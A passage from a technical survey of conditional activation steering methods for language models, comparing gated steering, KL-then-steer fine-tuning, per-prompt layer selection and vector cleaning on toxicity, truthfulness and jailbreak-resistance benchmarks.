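| LinEAS, gates fitted separately | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (ReLU) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| LinEAS, gates trained jointly (sigmoid) | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
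| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The last three rows are other conditional methods. CAST switches steering on when the activation is similar enough to a reference direction. MERA scales the edit by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a full matrix, which has many more parameters and should have no effect on protected inputs. ReLU and sigmoid are two functions that can turn the classifier's score into a steering strength.

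Gates lowered toxicity for every method and model. For LinEAS, part of this gain came with extra damage, as perplexity on Gemma2-2B rose from 14.8 to about 15.4. For CAA on the same model, gates lowered toxicity, reduced perplexity from 15.5 to 14.8, and left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 51.8%. Gating also did better on the full curves of toxicity against damage.

Training the gates jointly had no consistent advantage over training them separately. It did better on Gemma2-2B, worse on Qwen-1.5B and about the same or worse on Qwen-7B. Gated CAA, which fits every vector and every gate separately, produced less toxic output than ungated LinEAS on all three models. In this experiment, adding a control set reduced toxicity more than fitting the layers together did.

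CAA without gates beat LinEAS on two of the three models. Here CAA edited attention outputs at a tuned strength, so the result supports the view that its earlier collapse on the residual stream was largely due to the location and size of the edits.

The table leaves some doubt about which gate is best, because each method runs at its own strength and some methods have more versions to choose from. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares gates more strictly, using the same direction and strength for every gate.

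Wikipedia and MMLU serve as the unrelated prompts in these experiments. In a smaller case study that shows the effect more directly, Ferrando and colleagues steered a model away from the topic of bananas, using refusals as the target and sentences about other subjects as controls. When given the start of a fairy tale, the unsteered model continued the story. With CAA or ITI but no gates, the model wrote about program code instead. With gates, it continued the story even at twice the steering strength.

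They tried the same idea with an image generator, using CAA to blur pictures of six subjects, including castles and astronauts. CAA blurred every picture about equally without gates. Adding gates meant that it mainly blurred pictures containing the subject, though it usually blurred the whole picture rather than just the subject.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

An operator can also leave the vector alone and train the model to cope with it. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, call this KL-then-steer. Because it changes the weights first, it is steering plus a round of fine-tuning. One training step works as follows:

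1. Pick a concept such as crime or anger, and build a difference-of-means vector from a few sentence pairs.
2. Multiply it by a random positive or negative strength, and add it to the model's activations.
3. Update the model with LoRA so that its answers to ordinary questions stay close to the original model's.

On some steps the model runs without a vector, so that its unsteered behaviour doesn't drift. The loss is

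$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p'_{v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big],$$

where $p'_v$ gives the token probabilities of the trained model with vector $v$, and $p$ gives those of the original model without steering. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two are identical.

This loss would teach the model to ignore steering altogether if its effect extended to all prompts. Stickland and colleagues say this doesn't happen in practice because the training uses ordinary questions, which look quite different from attacks on the model. The method therefore depends on this training not generalising too strongly to attacks.

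They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a vector for harmlessness. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded and the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. A "prefill" attack writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success (%) | Prefill success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
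| Original | −0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| Trained | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| Trained | −0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| Trained | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At the highest strength, both models resisted attacks equally well, and the trained one lost less quality, though still more than a point. On jailbreaks alone, the trained model at a strength of −0.5 resisted about as well as the original at −0.75, with a quality score of 6.43 instead of 4.67.

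The trained model also tolerated a different vector, one against sycophancy. With this vector, it followed users' wrong suggestions less often than the original model did and answered more questions correctly. But Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still succeeded far too often for high-stakes use.

"Steering Without Side Effects" also tested steering the original model only when a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the prompt. This worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a classifier, but it requires a second model of similar size, while KL-then-steer requires one training run.

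### Steering only near the fitting data

COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), steers less on prompts unlike the data used to fit it. Last-token activations at a given layer have nearly the same length, so COBRAS treats them as points on a hypersphere, a sphere in thousands of dimensions, and changes only their direction.

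COBRAS computes a new direction for every activation. It takes a weighted average of the directions towards desired examples and subtracts a weighted average of the directions towards undesired ones, giving nearby examples more weight. The weights also depend on a Schrödinger bridge, which pairs desired and undesired examples in the way that departs least from random motion on the sphere.

Two factors then set the strength. The first is

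$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa \cos(x,\mu)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the difference-of-means direction, $\cos(x,\mu)$ is its cosine similarity to the activation $x$, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the strength changes. With $\kappa = 1$, an activation that already points along $\mu$ gets a factor of 0.12, and one that points the opposite way gets 0.88.

The other factor is a support gate. COBRAS scores how close the last token of the prompt lies to the fitting examples, and finds the share $r$ of held-out reference prompts that lie closer. The gate is

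$$g = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right).$$

If $p = 0.9$, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts gets half the usual steering strength, and one less familiar than all of them gets no steering. COBRAS computes this scaling factor once per prompt and keeps it for the whole response, whereas DSAS computes a new gate for each token.

Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS and seven other methods on TruthfulQA and tested them on four other datasets. On TruthfulQA itself, COBRAS raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43% to 68% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 37% to 66% on Mistral-7B and from 65% to 70% on Qwen2.5-7B. COBRAS scored highest on all three models, though its lead was sometimes within a standard deviation.

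On GSM8K and MMLU, COBRAS kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models. Several other methods lost a lot of accuracy, especially on GSM8K with Llama and Mistral. ODESteer, which also adapts its direction to the activation, did about as well as COBRAS on Qwen. COBRAS was also among the most accurate methods on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where some methods clearly lost accuracy.

Most of this protection seems to come from the gate. Dalili and colleagues added the same simple gate, based on distance to the nearest undesired examples, to CAA, ODESteer, SphericalSteer and COBRAS. With it, all four methods kept GSM8K and MMLU accuracy near the unsteered level on Llama, but the gate lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

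These tests show that COBRAS can leave other prompts alone. If the gate closes, the model is unchanged, so high accuracy on arithmetic is expected. That accuracy doesn't show whether the truthfulness learned on TruthfulQA carries over to other questions.

### Choosing layers for each prompt

A fixed set of layers may suit some prompts and over-steer others. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) chooses the layers separately for each prompt. It applies ordinary CAA vectors to two 8-billion-parameter models, on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits.

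A small network ranks the layers from an embedding of the prompt, and a separate classifier predicts which answer steering should favour. The method first steers the top-ranked layer, then adds one layer at a time, checking the effect with a short run after each. It stops when the gain levels off, and never uses more than five layers. On average it used 2.6 layers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.8 on Aya-Expanse-8B.

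Nelwan and Wicaksono count a case as severe over-steering if the perplexity of the model's written explanation rises by more than 100. They report one such case for their method and 227 for the strongest global rule, which uses the same layers for every prompt.

The contrast is less general than it sounds. That global rule picks its layers using the correct answers to the test questions, so nobody could deploy it. The deployable global rule caused no severe cases, although it steered less effectively. Of the 942 severe cases in the study, 915 came from one trait on one model at one steering strength.

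With each vector at full strength, the number of cases in that combination rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. When Nelwan and Wicaksono divided the strength by the square root of the number of layers, no combination of trait and model had more than 17 severe cases. So the total size of the stacked edits caused much of the problem.

The collapse also resembles the crowding that normalisation can cause. The steering direction took up more and more of the final residual stream, whose norm was no larger than usual, until the model produced nearly the same text for every prompt.

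Choosing layers per prompt also helped on questions that the model already answered as intended. With five layers, the strongest global rule turned 249 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 228. The new method corrected more answers than it made wrong for every trait on both models. However, all of these test questions resemble the training questions, so it is unknown whether the layer ranking would work on other tasks.

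### Removing the sharp part of a vector

Some of the damage may come from a small part of the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) bases this diagnosis on how sharply the output responds to changes in the vector.

 The behavioural loss $L(v)$ is the average of $-\log p$ for a word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Its second derivatives with respect to the vector form a matrix,

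$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v).$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which a small change to the vector changes the output most abruptly. $H$ depends on the Jacobian of all the later layers, so it contains information that a difference of means lacks.

The correction subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the $k$ sharpest directions $e_1, \dots, e_k$:

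$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i^{\top} v)\, e_i .$$

Suppose $v = (0.2, 0.98)$, with a curvature of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The first coordinate accounts for only 4% of the squared length, but setting it to zero reduces the second-order term $\tfrac12 v^{\top} H v$ from 2.48 to 0.48 and barely changes the vector's direction.

Azizi and colleagues used $k = 15$ and estimated the directions from 12 prompts. The sharp part made up 1% to 5% of the squared length of CAA vectors in three models. Removing it gave better generated text than plain CAA in all 25 conditions they tested. At one layer of Mistral-7B, for example, the positive sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Removing too many directions can make results worse. On one sycophancy test, $k = 5$ worked better than $k = 25$.

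The improvement is more certain than the explanation for it. Vectors made only of sharp directions left 60% to 88% of sentiment prompts leaning the wrong way, but random vectors did much the same in most conditions. Azizi and colleagues also found that steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the vector is meant to strengthen it. Their main tests use new prompts for the same tasks, so the results are stronger evidence of a better vector than of protection for unrelated prompts.

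### Giving better examples more weight

The fitting data offer another place to intervene. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan argue that plain averages mix strong examples of a concept with weak ones and with unrelated content. They score each example $z$ by its influence,

$$-\,q^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the model's ordinary training loss on $z$, and $q$ is the direction in weight space that makes completions with the concept more likely than completions without it. The matrix $G$ measures curvature, and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The score estimates how much extra training on $z$ would strengthen the concept and discounts changes that would disturb the model's other predictions.

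The method standardises the scores at each layer and turns them into weights with a softmax. Two examples with scores of 1 and −1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 4. Every example keeps some weight, so the method emphasises good examples more than it deletes harmful ones.

Dixon and colleagues applied the weights to Linear-AcT and LinEAS, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. The table gives the percentage of output that a language model judged toxic. The first column appears to use held-out Jigsaw comments, and the next two use RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET).

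| Model and method | Jigsaw | RTP | TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 34.4 | 10.7 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 55.0 |
| Linear-AcT | 8.3 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 32.4 | 52.4 |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 26.8 | 12.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 56.2 |
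| Linear-AcT | 25.7 | 7.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.5 | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 55.4 |

Weighting helped LinEAS and did little harm to the model, but with Linear-AcT it did serious damage, and Llama's MMLU accuracy fell almost to chance. Weighting a few examples heavily effectively shrinks the sample, and Linear-AcT had also performed poorly with small samples in the LinEAS experiments.

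Weighting helped LinEAS mostly on the familiar dataset, Jigsaw, where it cut the remaining toxicity by 81% for Gemma and 49% for Llama. On TET, the reductions were only 12% and 16%.

The unweighted rows also do not suggest that the main advantage of joint fitting is better transfer to new datasets. On Llama, LinEAS left 61% less toxicity than Linear-AcT on the familiar Jigsaw comments, but only 40% less on the new prompts in TET. On Gemma, LinEAS was slightly behind on Jigsaw, further behind on RTP and slightly ahead on TET.

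### When the gate meets new prompts

A gate is a classifier, and it can fail on new prompts just as a steering vector can. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour version of CAST on logical fallacies. The gate separated its reference texts well, but those were short concluding sentences. On the actual task, it was supposed to select only some tokens for steering, but it selected 98% of them.

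Stickland and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. They trained a probe on harmful requests and ordinary chat requests. It classified only 80% of MT-Bench questions as safe, so one harmless question in five would have received the full edit. Llama Guard 2 classified all the MT-Bench questions as safe.

Linear gates like those in DSAS can misfire on new kinds of prompts. The basic version uses only five directions, derived from the source and control texts, so differences along other directions don't affect the gate. Computer code, for example, might differ greatly from both sets of texts but still fall on the toxic side of the boundary, and the gate would then open with high confidence.

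A support gate avoids this error because it closes on anything far from the fitting data. But it is more likely to miss prompts that should be steered, because distance alone doesn't distinguish a new form of the behaviour from an unrelated subject. For example, a toxic comment in Korean and a question about tax law may both be far from the English comments a gate was fitted on, though only the tax question should go unsteered.

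Gates can also open too readily when the undesired behaviour is rare. *GAPS* (2026) gives each coordinate its own gate, which opens when the coordinate's value is more likely under the undesired concept than under the desired one. This lowered Gemma-3's toxicity from 6.52% to 0.48% at a matched loss of ability. The calculation assumes that both concepts are equally common. If a value is nine times as likely under the toxic concept, the calculated probability of toxicity is 90%, but the correct figure is about 8% if only one input in a hundred is toxic. Gates trained on equal numbers of source and control texts have the same bias towards opening.

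Finally, a control loss protects only what its examples cover. In the toxicity experiments, the controls for DSAS were 32 non-toxic sentences from the same collection as the toxic ones. MMLU scores held up well, which suggests that the protection extended beyond such sentences, but the accepted steering strengths were chosen partly based on those scores. The penalty also compares averages over each text. If steering moves one token's activation up by 1 and another's down by 1, the average doesn't change and the penalty is zero, even though either change could spoil a calculation that depends on that token. It would therefore be useful to add arithmetic and code to the control set and to penalize changes to individual tokens.
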